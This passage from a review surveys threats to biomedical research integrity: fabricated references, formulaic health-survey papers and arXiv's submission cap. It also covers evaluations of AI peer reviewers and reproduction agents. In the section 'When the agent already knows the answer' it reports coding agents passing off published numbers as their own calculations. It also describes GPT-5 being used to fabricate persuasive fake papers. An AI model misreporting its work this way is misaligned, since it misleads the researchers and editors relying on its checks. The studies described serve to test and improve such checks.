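An AI system that searched the literature in 2022 would have found the claim in a leading journal, with hundreds of citations and several follow-up studies that appeared to support it. A system like Co-Scientist could reasonably have ranked a blood test based on microbes near the top of its list. The expert audit of Kosmos might not have caught the mistake, because an auditor who checked the statement against published papers would probably have marked it as supported. An AI agent that reran the original code on the normalised data would have got the same high accuracy.

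ScienceBlog's *Science’s AI Revolution Is Being Strangled by a 400-Year-Old Publishing System* reports a related concern from Chew, the physician who wrote about AI discoveries delayed by slow journals. He argues that if doctors cannot see how a medical AI system reaches its answers, its developers should not also build it on research that nobody can check.

Checking for retractions solves only part of the problem. A search tool can exclude a retracted paper, but a model trained before June 2024 may still repeat the claim from its training data. A retraction also covers only one paper, so studies that reused the data may remain in the literature without any warning. Errington and colleagues note that scientists often keep citing papers even after retraction.

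AI could help by searching the methods sections of papers for every study that used a withdrawn dataset. A person could confirm each match in minutes by checking where the data came from. Deciding whether a study's conclusion still holds without that data would take longer. Hermida and colleagues needed a full reanalysis to do it.

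## Fabricated references and mass-produced health-survey papers

It took specialists to find the errors in the retracted cancer study, but a simple search is enough to catch an invented reference, like those some FDA staff found in Elsa's answers. Medical journals have still published thousands of references to nonexistent papers since 2023.

### An audit of 97 million references

In May 2026 *The Lancet* published an audit by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and his colleagues. They examined about 2.5 million papers from the open-access part of PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical research, published between January 2023 and 18 February 2026. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes the method, which had five main steps:

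1. Select the references that carry a PubMed identifier, a number that should lead to one particular paper.
2. Look up each number and compare the paper it leads to with the details in the reference.
3. Discard harmless mismatches, such as abbreviated titles.
4. Search for the remaining papers in four databases: PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar.
5. Classify a reference as fabricated if none of the four contains the paper. If one does, classify the reference as an ordinary error with the wrong number.

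The team used AI to separate fabricated references from formatting differences. But Topaz told ThePrint that the core of the method is a yes-or-no check of whether a paper exists (*1 in every 277 biomedical papers worldwide has a fake citation*, 2026).

Of 97.1 million references, 4,046 were fabricated, or about one in 24,000. They appeared in 2,810 papers, and the rate rose steeply:

| Period | Papers with at least one fabricated reference | Fabricated references per 10,000 papers |
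|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 | About 4 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 | 51.3 (last three months) |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 | 56.9 |

The checker's precision was 91%, so about nine in 100 references it called fabricated were false alarms, or roughly 360 of the 4,046. If false alarms were equally common in every year, they would make up more than a third of the 2023 rate but very little of the 2026 rate, so the real increase would be even steeper. The team tested the method on 500 records. In Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical evidence, said the audit left out considerable detail about its methods.

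The team did not measure how many fabricated references the checker missed, as Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) points out. The team also left out the 23% of references without a PubMed identifier. Fakes may be especially common among these, because a fake reference has an identifier only if somebody makes one up or software attaches another paper's.

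An experiment with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, suggests what the audit could miss. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, 35 of the 176 references the model supplied on mental health were fabricated. Thirty-three of the fakes had a DOI, another kind of identifier. Of these DOIs, 21 led to real but unrelated papers and 12 led nowhere. A checker that starts from working identifiers would miss those 12.

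Another audit, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), found much higher numbers. It covered 111 million references in four archives and estimated that 146,932 fabricated ones appeared in 2025 alone. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) gives that audit's estimated rate for PubMed Central as 0.27%. If that is a share of references, there was about one fake for every seven papers of average length, compared with one for every 195 papers in Topaz's figures for late 2025. Both audits found a sharp rise after mid-2024, but a gap this large within the same archive must come mostly from their methods.

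Automated audits can also overcount fabricated references. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported that 17% of the references in 50 survey papers about language models could not be traced. The new version corrects this and no longer treats an unanswered database query as evidence that a paper does not exist.

### Did language models write them?

The rate stayed flat throughout 2023 and began to climb in mid-2024. Topaz and his colleagues connect the rise to language models, which became widely available in late 2022 and 2023. Papers usually take 100 to 200 days to get from submission to publication, but 200 days after the end of 2022 is July 2023, a year before the rise. The explanation therefore also depends on researchers taking time to adopt the tools and write their papers. This is plausible, but the audit did not measure it.

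The fabricated references also look like the work of a language model. They fit the topic, follow the right format and name real researchers. Before language models, a person would have had to invent each one by hand. The team could not determine the cause, but it mentions other possible factors, including changes in what PubMed Central indexes and growth in paper mills, businesses that sell low-quality or fraudulent manuscripts. For example, two authors appeared together on 11 papers in one surgical journal, and those papers contained 15 fabricated references in total. Paper mills can use language models too, so both explanations may be right.

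In September 2026, Topaz's team published *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, a test that found models still make such mistakes. The team notes that an audit of published papers cannot show which models produced the fake references.

Comparing papers with and without signs of AI-assisted wording would give better evidence. The comparison would work best on papers from 2024, because by the end of 2025 few biomedical papers lacked such signs. Because AI use is so widespread, if only one paper in 277 contains a detected fake reference, the great majority of authors who write with AI either don't ask it for references or check the ones it gives them.

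### What a fake reference says about a paper

A fake reference shows that the authors, reviewers and journal all failed to check it. It provides no evidence for the sentence that cites it, though that sentence may still be true, and an experiment reported in the same paper may still be sound.

A fake reference can do more harm in a review article than in a laboratory study, where it may support only a background remark in the introduction. A review's references are its evidence, and reviews had a 57% higher rate of fabrication than other papers. In one paper on urinary surgery, 18 of 30 references were fake. Topaz says in Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* that other papers already cite some of the fake references, and that fake references appear in systematic reviews that inform patient care.

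Researchers disagree about what journals should do. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, two former medical journal editors, want journals to retract any paper with a fabricated reference, because authors are responsible for everything in it. Topaz prefers a correction when one or two fakes are incidental to the findings. This may describe many of the affected papers, since 91% had only one or two. He thinks many of these fakes were honest mistakes. In *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct*, Mohammad Hosseini and David Resnik focus on citations that serve as a paper's data.

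A fake reference is a good reason to examine the whole paper more closely, because authors who did not check a reference may not have checked their code or tables either. Only deleting the reference is therefore too lenient, but retracting every affected paper would remove some sound results over a trivial error.

Hosseini told Retraction Watch that the audit had found only the "tip of the iceberg". He is more worried about AI-generated references to real papers that are inaccurate or biased. Some references fall between real and fake. In *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, Naddaf and Quill describe a dental journal's citation of the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac. He did not recognise the reference, though its title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021.

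### A disease that does not exist

A source can exist and still contain made-up findings. In 2024 a team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström at the University of Gothenburg invented "bixonimania", a skin condition supposedly caused by looking at screens and rubbing one's eyes. The team uploaded two fake studies of it to a preprint server. Futurism reports that within weeks, ChatGPT and Gemini were describing the disease as real.

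The studies contained obvious jokes. Their acknowledgments mentioned colleagues at the Starship Enterprise, and at least one study stated that the entire paper was made up, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether AI Knew It Was Fake*. *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* reports that three researchers in India nevertheless cited the preprints in a paper in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal, which later retracted it.

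Topaz's method would probably have missed these references because the preprints were online, but reading a page or two would have revealed that they were fake. The hoax shows that a false claim can pass from a preprint to a chatbot and into a journal without anyone reading the original. It involved one disease and models from 2024, so it does not show how often chatbots repeat false medical claims.

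### One factor, one disease

A paper with real references and data can also mislead. The US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) combines interviews, physical examinations and laboratory tests. It recruits around 10,000 new people in each two-year round, and the latest round recorded over 700 variables. Anyone can download the data and use free software packages to extract and analyse them.

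In *Explosion of formulaic research articles*, Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025) found 341 papers that linked one factor in the survey to one health condition, published in 147 journals between 2014 and 9 October 2024. Most followed the same template, which researchers can reuse for another paper by changing the factor or the disease. They choose a factor, such as vitamin D in the blood, and a disease, such as depression. They then calculate whether people with more of the factor are more likely to have the disease, adjust for things like age, sex and smoking, and report a link.

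Maupin, Suchak and colleagues (2025), in *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era*, found 411 papers from January 2021 to July 2025 that tested the same factor and disease in the same national population as another paper.

| Year | One-factor papers (Suchak and colleagues) | Redundant papers (Maupin and colleagues) | All NHANES papers (Maupin and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
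| 2021 | About 4 (average for 2014–2021) | 3 | 1,944 |
| 2022 | 33 | 12 | 2,535 |
| 2023 | 82 | – | – |
| 2024 | 190 (to 9 October) | 198 | 5,182 |

The number of redundant papers rose about 17-fold in two years, while the total doubled. Both searches were narrow, so there are probably more of these papers than the table shows.

Journals published six papers within a year on the link between chronic kidney disease and a score for diet and lifestyle. All six draw on the same survey, so at best they reproduce one another's results rather than independently confirm them.

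### How testing many pairs produces false links

Suppose a group takes 20 factors and 10 diseases from a survey and tests all 200 pairs, of which ten have a real link. With 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate, the group would detect eight of the real links and also find nine or ten false ones. More than half of its positive results would be wrong.

Readers could see the problem if the group put all 200 tests in one paper, but not if it writes a separate paper about each positive result, because each paper would then show only one test and its significant p-value. The same thing happens without any dishonesty if 200 groups each test one pair and only those with a positive result publish. Seven hundred variables form about 245,000 pairs, so testing every pair would give more than 12,000 positive results even if none of the variables were related.

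Choosing which years to analyse also raises the risk of false positives. A researcher who tests for a nonexistent link in four separate periods has a 19% chance of a positive result in at least one. Suchak and colleagues examined 14 papers on an inflammation score based on blood-cell counts, and ten used only some of the available years. Two papers linked the score to diabetes, one with data from 2003 to 2018 and the other with data from 2017 to 2020, although the survey had suitable data from 1999 to 2020. There may have been good reasons for these choices, but papers usually don't explain them, so readers can't tell.

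Statisticians can correct for multiple tests. Suchak and colleagues did this for depression, the most popular condition, which 28 papers had linked to something in the survey. They used the Benjamini–Yekutieli method, which limits the expected share of false results among those that pass:

adjusted p = p × m × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m) / k

Here m is the number of tests and k is the result's rank, counting from the smallest p-value. For 28 tests, the sum in brackets is about 3.93. The vitamin D result had a p-value of 0.032 and ranked 23rd, so its adjusted value is 0.032 × 28 × 3.93 / 23, or 0.153. That is well above the usual threshold of 0.05. Only 13 of the 28 links remained significant after this correction.

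The number 13 depends heavily on the correction method. All 28 links would have passed a common, less strict correction that leaves out the sum in brackets, because their largest p-value was 0.044. Suchak and colleagues chose the stricter one because many measurements in the survey are related to each other. But they counted only the 28 published tests. Nobody knows how many other factors researchers tried without finding a link, and including those would make the correction even stricter. The 13 links are therefore the stronger results, but 13 is not an estimate of how many links are real.

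A link can also be statistically solid and still misleading. The survey measures people only once, so a link between exercise and depression may mean that exercise protects against depression or that depressed people exercise less. Maupin and colleagues report that the vitamin D link disappeared in an analysis that accounted for diet quality and whether people could afford enough food. Three simpler papers that had reported the link had 30 citations in total, while the more careful analysis had two. An AI system that draws on the literature may well count the simpler papers as stronger evidence.

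### How much of the surge is due to AI?

Maupin and colleagues showed that AI could produce such papers. They asked language models to reword three published NHANES studies, then changed the numbers to fit a slightly different group of people. Each paper took about two hours. A leading plagiarism detector found no more than 5% overlap with any single source, too little to trigger a warning. The test covered only three papers, and the team did not submit them to a journal, so it is unknown whether editors would have accepted them.

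Language models can hardly explain the first jump in one-factor papers, from about four a year to 33 in 2022, because ChatGPT came out only at the end of that year. Ready-made software for downloading and analysing the survey is a more likely cause, since a researcher who has written one such paper can produce the next by changing two words in the code.

The authors' locations also point to other causes. Two of the 25 papers from before 2021 had a main author in China, compared with 292 of the 316 from 2021 onwards. Researchers in many countries had access to AI tools, so this concentration suggests that local career incentives or a few organised groups played a large part. Suchak and colleagues mention both possibilities but do not claim that any individual paper came from a paper mill.

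AI probably made an existing practice faster and harder to detect. Redundant papers were rare until 2023, and the timing fits the arrival of tools that can reword a manuscript, but Maupin and colleagues say they cannot tell from their counts how the papers were produced. In *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*, Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026) see growing evidence that AI-assisted workflows are partly responsible. Surveying the papers' authors would help, but those who bought a paper would have little reason to answer honestly.

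### What journals have done

Similar manuscripts have overwhelmed the processes at some journals, according to *More science friction for less science fiction* (Byrne and Stender, 2025). Publishers have responded mainly by making such papers harder to submit. In May 2025, Frontiers, which had published 29% of the redundant papers, began requiring independent validation of every study based on a health dataset (Retraction Watch, *Journal bans drug safety database papers as they flood the literature*, 2025). One Frontiers journal had published about 30 papers in 2023 based on the FDA's database of drug side effects, and more than 120 in 2024.

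Requiring validation is sensible. In the example with 200 pairs, a test on a second survey would confirm six of the eight real links on average and usually none of the false ones. The test would not remove links that come from a shared cause such as poverty, because these would appear in the second survey too.

Other publishers have gone further. NYU's *Journals and Publishers Crack Down on Research From Open Health Data Sets* reports that two major ones now automatically reject the vast majority of papers based on public health data. Rumi Chunara, an NYU researcher who sometimes uses such data, considers the new policies reasonable. The policies save reviewers a lot of time, but they will also block some good studies. Suchak and colleagues thought many of the links were of interest, even in the formulaic papers.

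Suchak and colleagues also want the survey's managers to make researchers apply for access and quote an account number in their papers. This may not be enough. UK Biobank, a large British health database, already requires researchers to apply, yet *Journal of Global Health’s Guidelines for Reporting Analyses of Big Data Repositories* cites warnings about a proliferation of low-quality papers based on its data.

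It is too early to say whether any of these rules work. Maupin and colleagues' count ends in July 2025, only two months after Frontiers introduced its policy, and they warn that individual publishers' rules may send weak papers to other publishers. A 2026 count across all publishers would show whether the total has fallen.

Journals have done less about fabricated references. When Topaz's team finished its audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers. Taylor & Francis told Retraction Watch that it returns manuscripts with suspicious references to their authors, and PLOS said it was exploring ways to screen all submissions. Topaz wants every journal to run an automatic check before peer review. This would take reviewers no extra time, but a person should confirm each flagged reference, since about one in eleven would be flagged wrongly if the check were as precise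 as the audit.

### The limit of two papers a month

Preprint servers have fewer chances than journals to stop a bad paper. The largest, arXiv, mainly covers physics, mathematics and computer science, but also accepts biology papers. Its volunteer moderators check whether a paper meets basic scholarly standards but do not verify its findings. Monthly submissions nearly doubled from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026. According to Gault (2026), a small share of authors submit many poor papers, which can delay everyone else's by days or weeks.

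The server had already tried other measures. In late 2025 it stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science, and in January 2026 it began requiring an established author to vouch for each new author. In May it announced a one-year ban for authors who clearly had not checked AI-generated text, for example because it contained invented references. Experts welcomed the ban but doubted that anyone could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026).

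Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has let each person submit only two papers a month. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) describes the limit as a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. 闻乐 (2026) reports that rejected papers count towards the limit. This gives authors a reason to submit their best work first. But the limit applies only to the person who submits a paper. According to the astronomy blog telescoper (2026), large collaborations will probably get around it by having members take turns submitting. A paper mill with many clients could do the same.

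Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 submissions in October, 4% more than in September. October is a day longer, so the daily average rose by only 1%. Doubling every two years means growth of about 3% a month, so the cap may have slowed the increase slightly, but a difference this small in a single month could easily be chance.

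The total is also a poor measure of the limit's success, because the limit is meant to protect moderators' time. If a few people who used to submit ten weak papers each now submit two, moderators could have less to reject even as the total grows. Comparing waiting times and the number of papers rejected before and after October would show whether this has happened.

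## AI reviewers and agents that reproduce published analyses

Caps on submissions reduce the number of papers that people have to check. AI could instead do more of the checking, at least where it needs no laboratory. *Peer review in the age of machines* (Kukula, 2026) cites a survey of more than 1,600 researchers, over half of whom had used AI tools in peer review, often in conflict with publishers' rules. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon et al., 2026) reports that the AI conference AAAI-26 ran a trial in which AI reviewed all 22,977 papers submitted to its main track. The medical journal *NEJM AI* is also trying AI review, in a process called "Fast Track".

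To check a paper fully without a laboratory, a reviewer must confirm that its references exist, look for errors, rerun the analysis and judge whether the conclusion follows. AI does some of these tasks much better than others.

### Do the references support the text?

A program can confirm that a reference exists by searching a few databases, as in the audit of 97 million references. Determining whether the source supports the sentence that cites it is harder, because the checker has to obtain the source and read it.

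Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, tested this along with other kinds of checking. They used AI models to plant 357 errors in copies of 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. To misreport a source, a model might change a number slightly or reverse the source's conclusion. They then tested 12 AI reviewers, including their own system, Skepthical. The table gives the highest share of errors that any single system found.

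| Planted error | Astrophysics | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Misreported source | 47% | 60% |
| Wrong or inconsistent number | 91% | 91% |
| Mathematical error | 76% | 91% |
| General issue, such as a contradiction | 82% | 84% |

Skepthical downloads the cited papers and compares them with the text. It found 47% of the misreported sources in astrophysics, and no other system found more than 27%. In machine learning, three systems that did not have to open the sources did slightly better than Skepthical, probably because the models had been trained on that literature. A medical journal should still require its checker to open every source, because a model's training data cannot include papers published after its training and may include claims that journals have since retracted.

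### Finding errors in a manuscript

Simple programs can find some errors without a language model. For example, statcheck recalculates p-values from the other numbers reported in a paper. If a paper gives a z-score of 2.0 and a p-value of 0.01, one of them is wrong, because a z-score of 2.0 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.046. But *Potential and limitations of a large language model in the statistical review* points out that statcheck depends on authors reporting results in a particular format. Language models can handle other formats and look for flaws in the reasoning.

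For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71, for about 30 cents a paper, and the worst found 30. Together, the systems found 93. In the seven cases they all missed, Litvak had deleted something a reader would need. For example, he removed one paper's statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged that it was missing.

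This is a serious weakness with the formulaic health-survey papers, because an AI reviewer may confirm every number in one without checking how many other links the authors tested.

Human reviewers also miss many errors. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* cites an experiment in which researchers planted nine significant errors in manuscripts about randomised trials. Peer reviewers found three on average, and nearly a quarter found one or none. We cannot compare this directly with the AI results, because the papers and errors differed. Litvak also warns that nobody knows how closely planted errors resemble the ones authors make.

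How many errors an AI reviewer finds depends heavily on the model. When Zubeldia and colleagues gave models a one-sentence request for a referee report, GPT-5.5 found about 60% of the astrophysics errors and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 12%. Detailed instructions raised Gemini's share to 37% but hardly changed GPT-5.5's. If a journal says only that it uses AI review, readers therefore learn little about how many errors the review is likely to catch.

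The more false alarms an AI checker raises, the more work it leaves for people. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), an AI checker flagged 316 possible mistakes in 60 published AI papers. Human researchers confirmed 263 of them (83%) and considered 86 of those substantive. At that rate, a journal with 1,000 submissions a month would receive about 5,300 flags. Checking them at ten minutes each would take five full-time editors.

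Error flags from weaker models can be almost useless. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) tested three openly available models on published articles from eight journals. The models reported "clear errors" in most of the articles, but in a small manual check, some of these claims were wrong and others concerned trivial slips, such as a missing decimal point.

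### Rerunning a published analysis

AI agents can also reproduce a published analysis, but they need the original data. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the original code as well as the data. *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues, 2026) had an agent read cancer papers and write its own code. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues, 2026) did the same for psychology, economics and political science.

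| Study | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Alizadeh and colleagues, Claude Code | 221 tasks from 54 papers | 93% of tasks correct; every task correct in 78% of papers |
| Alizadeh and colleagues, Codex | The same | 62% of tasks correct; every task correct in 36% of papers |
| Liu and colleagues | 2,190 claims from 20 papers | 77% reproduced to within 5% |
| Holtdirk and colleagues | 169 studies with a usable result | Same conclusion in 80%; effect size closely matched in 24% |

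Nearly all of Alizadeh and colleagues' tasks came from results that people had already reproduced with the same files. The 93% therefore measures how well the agent works when reproduction is possible, but many published papers lack usable data and code. Codex often failed for mundane reasons, such as a missing software package or a file path that existed only on the original author's computer.

Liu and colleagues provide the best biomedical evidence. The 20 papers they tested all use SEER, a US cancer registry that about 25,000 publications have relied on for their main analysis. The team split each paper's findings into single claims, such as the mean age at diagnosis of one type of breast cancer. One agent then wrote and ran code to recalculate each number, and another compared the result with the published one. The share of claims reproduced ranged from 53% in a paper on cervical cancer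 to 99% in one on bone tumours.

Of the 420 claims that the agent could not reproduce, about 60% failed because of the data, usually because the version used in the paper was no longer available. Another 11% failed because the paper did not describe the analysis fully enough, and 11% because the agent made a mistake. So a failed reproduction was seldom evidence that the paper was wrong. People also had to do much of the preparation, including finding and organising 39 data tables and 40 manuals and other documents. They often discovered that something was missing only partway through an analysis.

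### When the agent already knows the answer

Liu and colleagues' agent could read the published results, which makes its successes less convincing because it could have copied them. Alizadeh and colleagues' tests of Claude Code and Codex included ten tasks that were impossible because data or code were missing. Without the paper, both agents always recognised this. With the paper, Claude Code did so only 63% of the time and Codex 90%. In the other cases, they tended to give the number printed in the paper as if they had calculated it.

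The team also encouraged the agents to choose methods that brought their results closer to the published ones. Codex now recognised only 60% of the impossible tasks, but Claude Code recognised 70%, slightly more than with the paper alone. These percentages are rough because they come from ten tasks, each run three times. They still suggest that journals should not tell an agent which answer they hope to get.

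Liu and colleagues' agent reported failure on hundreds of claims, so it evidently did not just copy the published results. Hiding those results from the agent is a better safeguard against copying. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) hid them for 48 social-science papers in *Read the Paper, Write the Code*. One part of their system extracted a description of each paper's methods, and the agents received only that description and the data. The agents could still recover most of the published results, though success varied widely between models and papers.

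In Holtdirk and colleagues' results, the reproduction rate depends heavily on the meaning of "reproduced", because the model usually agreed with a paper on whether an effect existed but much less often on its size. In 82 studies that people had also reanalysed, the model reached the original conclusion in 95% and the people in 83%. The people could choose their own methods, while the model was instructed to test the paper's specific claim, so the difference doesn't show that the model was more accurate. The human project needed 507 analysts and several years to cover 100 studies, so even a rough automated check could help decide which papers people should examine.

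### Changing one choice at a time

Reproducing a result does not show whether the method was reasonable. Liu and colleagues therefore had agents change one analytical choice at a time, such as which patients to include, and check whether the conclusion still held. The agents flagged 55 of the 579 findings they had fully reproduced.

A cancer specialist on the team examined ten of the flagged cases and dismissed nine. In one of those, an agent had redefined bone cancer, which added 3,974 records and changed a conclusion about survival, but the specialist judged the new definition probably worse than the original. The tenth case, about where in the head and neck a rare melanoma was increasing, needs further review.

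Liu and colleagues take this as an encouraging sign that the papers are robust. That is plausible, but with one case in ten unresolved, the true rate of unresolved cases could be as high as about 40%, and the specialist was one of the paper's authors. The exercise also shows that experts still have to decide which alternatives are sensible.

Changing the analysis in this way could catch errors that a plain rerun would miss. In the retracted study of microbes in tumours, adding the human genome to the database would have been such a change, but an agent would have had to think of it, and the original authors and reviewers did not.

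### Judging whether the conclusion follows

Kim and colleagues asked 45 scientists to rate 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. More than half of the papers were in biology or health. Some criticisms came from the journals' reviewers and others from three AI models, which had access to the manuscript and any code. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, whether it was important and whether the reviewer had supported it with enough evidence.

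| Reviewer | Correct | Correct, important and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer of each paper | 92% | 48% |
| Worst human reviewer of each paper | 79% | 36% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 82% | 50% |

The AI models made more mistakes than the best human reviewer but spent less of their reviews on trivial points. They could make only five criticisms per paper, which may have helped by encouraging them to leave out weak ones. About a quarter of their criticisms were ones no human reviewer had raised. One scientist, who rarely had time to read the code, was impressed that an AI reviewer had done so.

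The models were weakest where a criticism depended on knowing the field. The scientists complained most often about AI comments requesting things that researchers in the field do not normally provide. Another common mistake was flagging information as missing when it was in the paper. Newer models may have improved on both, but an editor who forwards such comments unread will waste the authors' time.

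The scientists spent 469 hours on 109 assessments, more than four hours each. Editors would not need to be so thorough, but properly checking an AI review can take about as long as writing one.

Medical evidence reviewers make a similar judgement when they decide whether flaws in a trial could have distorted its result. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials*, models agreed with the overall verdict in published Cochrane reviews for 57.5% of trials when assessing the effect of being assigned a treatment, and for 70% when assessing the effect of following it. Part of the disagreement may come from the Cochrane verdicts themselves, since experts also disagree about such verdicts.

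AI can also help human reviewers. Kukula describes a system that suggests improvements to reviewers' reports. Reviewers who received suggestions wrote more specific comments, but the study found no measurable improvement in the revised papers.

### Did AI reviewers accept 82% of AI-written papers?

Kukula also writes that AI reviewers recommend accepting 82% of entirely AI-written manuscripts. Kukula takes the figure from a news story, but it appears to come from *BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025), where it is the highest of several results. The team had GPT-5 invent machine-learning papers without running any experiments. They tested five ways of making the papers persuasive, such as exaggerating the gains or hiding a gap in a proof, and a sixth that combined all five. Three older OpenAI models then scored the papers.

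The 82% acceptance rate applies only to papers with exaggerated gains, and only at the looser of two pass marks. At the stricter mark, acceptance ranged from 32% to 67% depending on the method. The team chose that mark to match the acceptance rate of a real conference, about 32%. So even at the stricter mark, the fake papers were accepted at least as often as genuine submissions, which is alarming.

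The AI reviewers sometimes noticed a problem and accepted the paper anyway. When the team asked them to look for fabrication in a mixture of real and fake papers, the share of papers with at least one warning rose from 57% to 86%, but the acceptance rate also rose, from 28% to 44%. Jiang and colleagues therefore recommend requiring a senior reviewer's approval for any paper with a warning. The AI reviewers could not run code or look up sources, so the study provides little evidence about systems that can.

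Honest AI-written papers may fare worse. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), an automated reviewer developed at Stanford accepted between 5% and 41% of papers from four research agents. It accepted 76% of the human papers that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted, and 52% of those the conference had rejected. The reviewer is therefore a poor judge of which papers to publish, though it is not simply biased towards AI.

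An AI-written paper has also passed human review. In *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe submitting three papers by their system, The AI Scientist, to a machine-learning workshop with the organisers' consent. One scored above the usual threshold for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as planned. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, so about two of three typical papers would have been accepted. The team had also picked the most promising outputs at each stage, and the team's own reviewers thought none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference. All the experiments were run on a computer and involved no laboratory work or patients.

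### Why a checker may share the author's mistakes

An AI reviewer is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the AI that wrote the report. Language models learn from much of the same text, so both may have learned the same retracted result or bad statistical habit. Suppose a report contains 20 false claims and the reviewer normally catches 70% of false claims. If its mistakes are unrelated to the writer's, six false claims will remain. If ten of the 20 come from something both models learned, the reviewer may miss all ten plus three of the others, leaving 13.

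Litvak's results suggest that AI reviewers tend to miss the same errors. If the 11 systems in his comparison had missed errors independently, they would almost certainly have caught all 100 between them, but all 11 missed the same seven. Those seven may have been harder for everyone, including humans. Combining different models still helped a lot, while running the same model three times found no additional errors.

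Kim and colleagues paired criticisms of the same paper from different reviewers. About 21% of the pairs from two AI models made the same point, compared with about 3% of the pairs from two human reviewers. Limiting the models to five criticisms may explain part of the gap, because it pushes them towards a paper's most obvious problems. Even so, three AI reviewers would give an editor fewer than three separate opinions.

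A model may also favour its own work, probably because training shapes both what it writes and which writing it rates highly. Asking a model to choose between its own analysis and a scientist's is therefore a bad way to find out which is right.

This problem also affects research on AI. Lu and colleagues report that newer models write better papers, but they base this on scores from their own automated reviewer. That reviewer accepted 52% of the papers that a conference had rejected, compared with 17% for human reviewers in an earlier experiment. Journals can reduce the problem by using models from several companies and, where possible, by doing a calculation or checking the source instead of relying on a model's opinion.

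### How much should journals rely on AI review?

Litvak argues that people will not have enough attention to review everything AI helps produce, and wants public tests of the systems that will review it instead. *Artificial Intelligence as a Safeguard for Clinical Scientific Integrity* proposes that medical journals use AI for routine checks and have experts concentrate on deeper questions. Kim and colleagues likewise see AI reviewers as an addition to human ones.

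Hullman (2026), in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, accepts AI for basic checks, such as looking for fake references or rerunning code. She objects when developers treat signs such as preregistration (publishing the analysis plan in advance) or consistency across many analyses as measures of scientific quality. She adds that true results can fail to replicate and false ones can replicate. If journals reward these signs, authors will focus on them at the expense of qualities that are harder to detect, such as a better theory.

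The microbe study supports Hullman's argument, since a simple automated reviewer might have credited the study for its models' success on held-back samples. She also doubts that leaving the final decision to people solves the problem, because busy reviewers tend to rely too much on whatever a system highlights. She asks developers to state what each signal is supposed to show, which decision it should inform and when it will mislead.

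Baumann and colleagues, in a paper Hullman discusses, call for a moratorium on AI-generated reviews. They found that these reviews are less diverse than human ones and that authors can raise their scores by having AI rewrite a paper. They want the moratorium to last until a system can resist this. Hullman replies that no system will ever fully resist it, since any measurable sign of quality gives authors a target. Her position fits the evidence better than a complete ban would. Finding a wrong number is useful even when an AI finds it, but the studies give journals little reason to let AI decide which papers to accept.

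### Recording how an agent reached its finding

Checkers could do more if they had a complete record of the work. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (Mo, 2026) points out that peer review assumes human authors who can be questioned and punished, and an AI agent cannot be held to account in the same way. Mo therefore wants agents' work to be observable by default, with checks that can grow with the volume of research and a clear record of who or what did each part.

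Such a record could take the machine-readable form that Ahn's review of biomedical agents discusses. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) shows one use for it. The study looks for numbers in AI-written papers that come from a different experiment than the one described, and it can trace them because the agents' complete working folders, including the result files, are public. A reader with only the finished paper would have no reason to doubt such a plausible number.

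An agent that keeps its own record could leave things out. *K-Dense BYOK* (2026) describes an open-source research assistant that solves this by having separate software compare the working folder before and after each command. The software also gives each file a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if the file changes. A matching fingerprint shows only that the file is unchanged since the software recorded it, not that the result is correct. The paper also cites a survey that found no shared scheme for what such records should contain, which makes it harder to build one checker for all of them.

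Baker, Cain and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Agentic Science on Public Infrastructure*, want agents to run their analyses on public computing systems that record every action. This would be especially useful for the health-survey papers. If the record showed that an agent had tested 200 pairs of factors and diseases, a reviewer could correct for all 200 tests instead of only the one in the paper. But researchers could still run the first 199 tests on their own computers and use the public system only for the one that gave a positive result.

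## Robot laboratories and shared testing facilities

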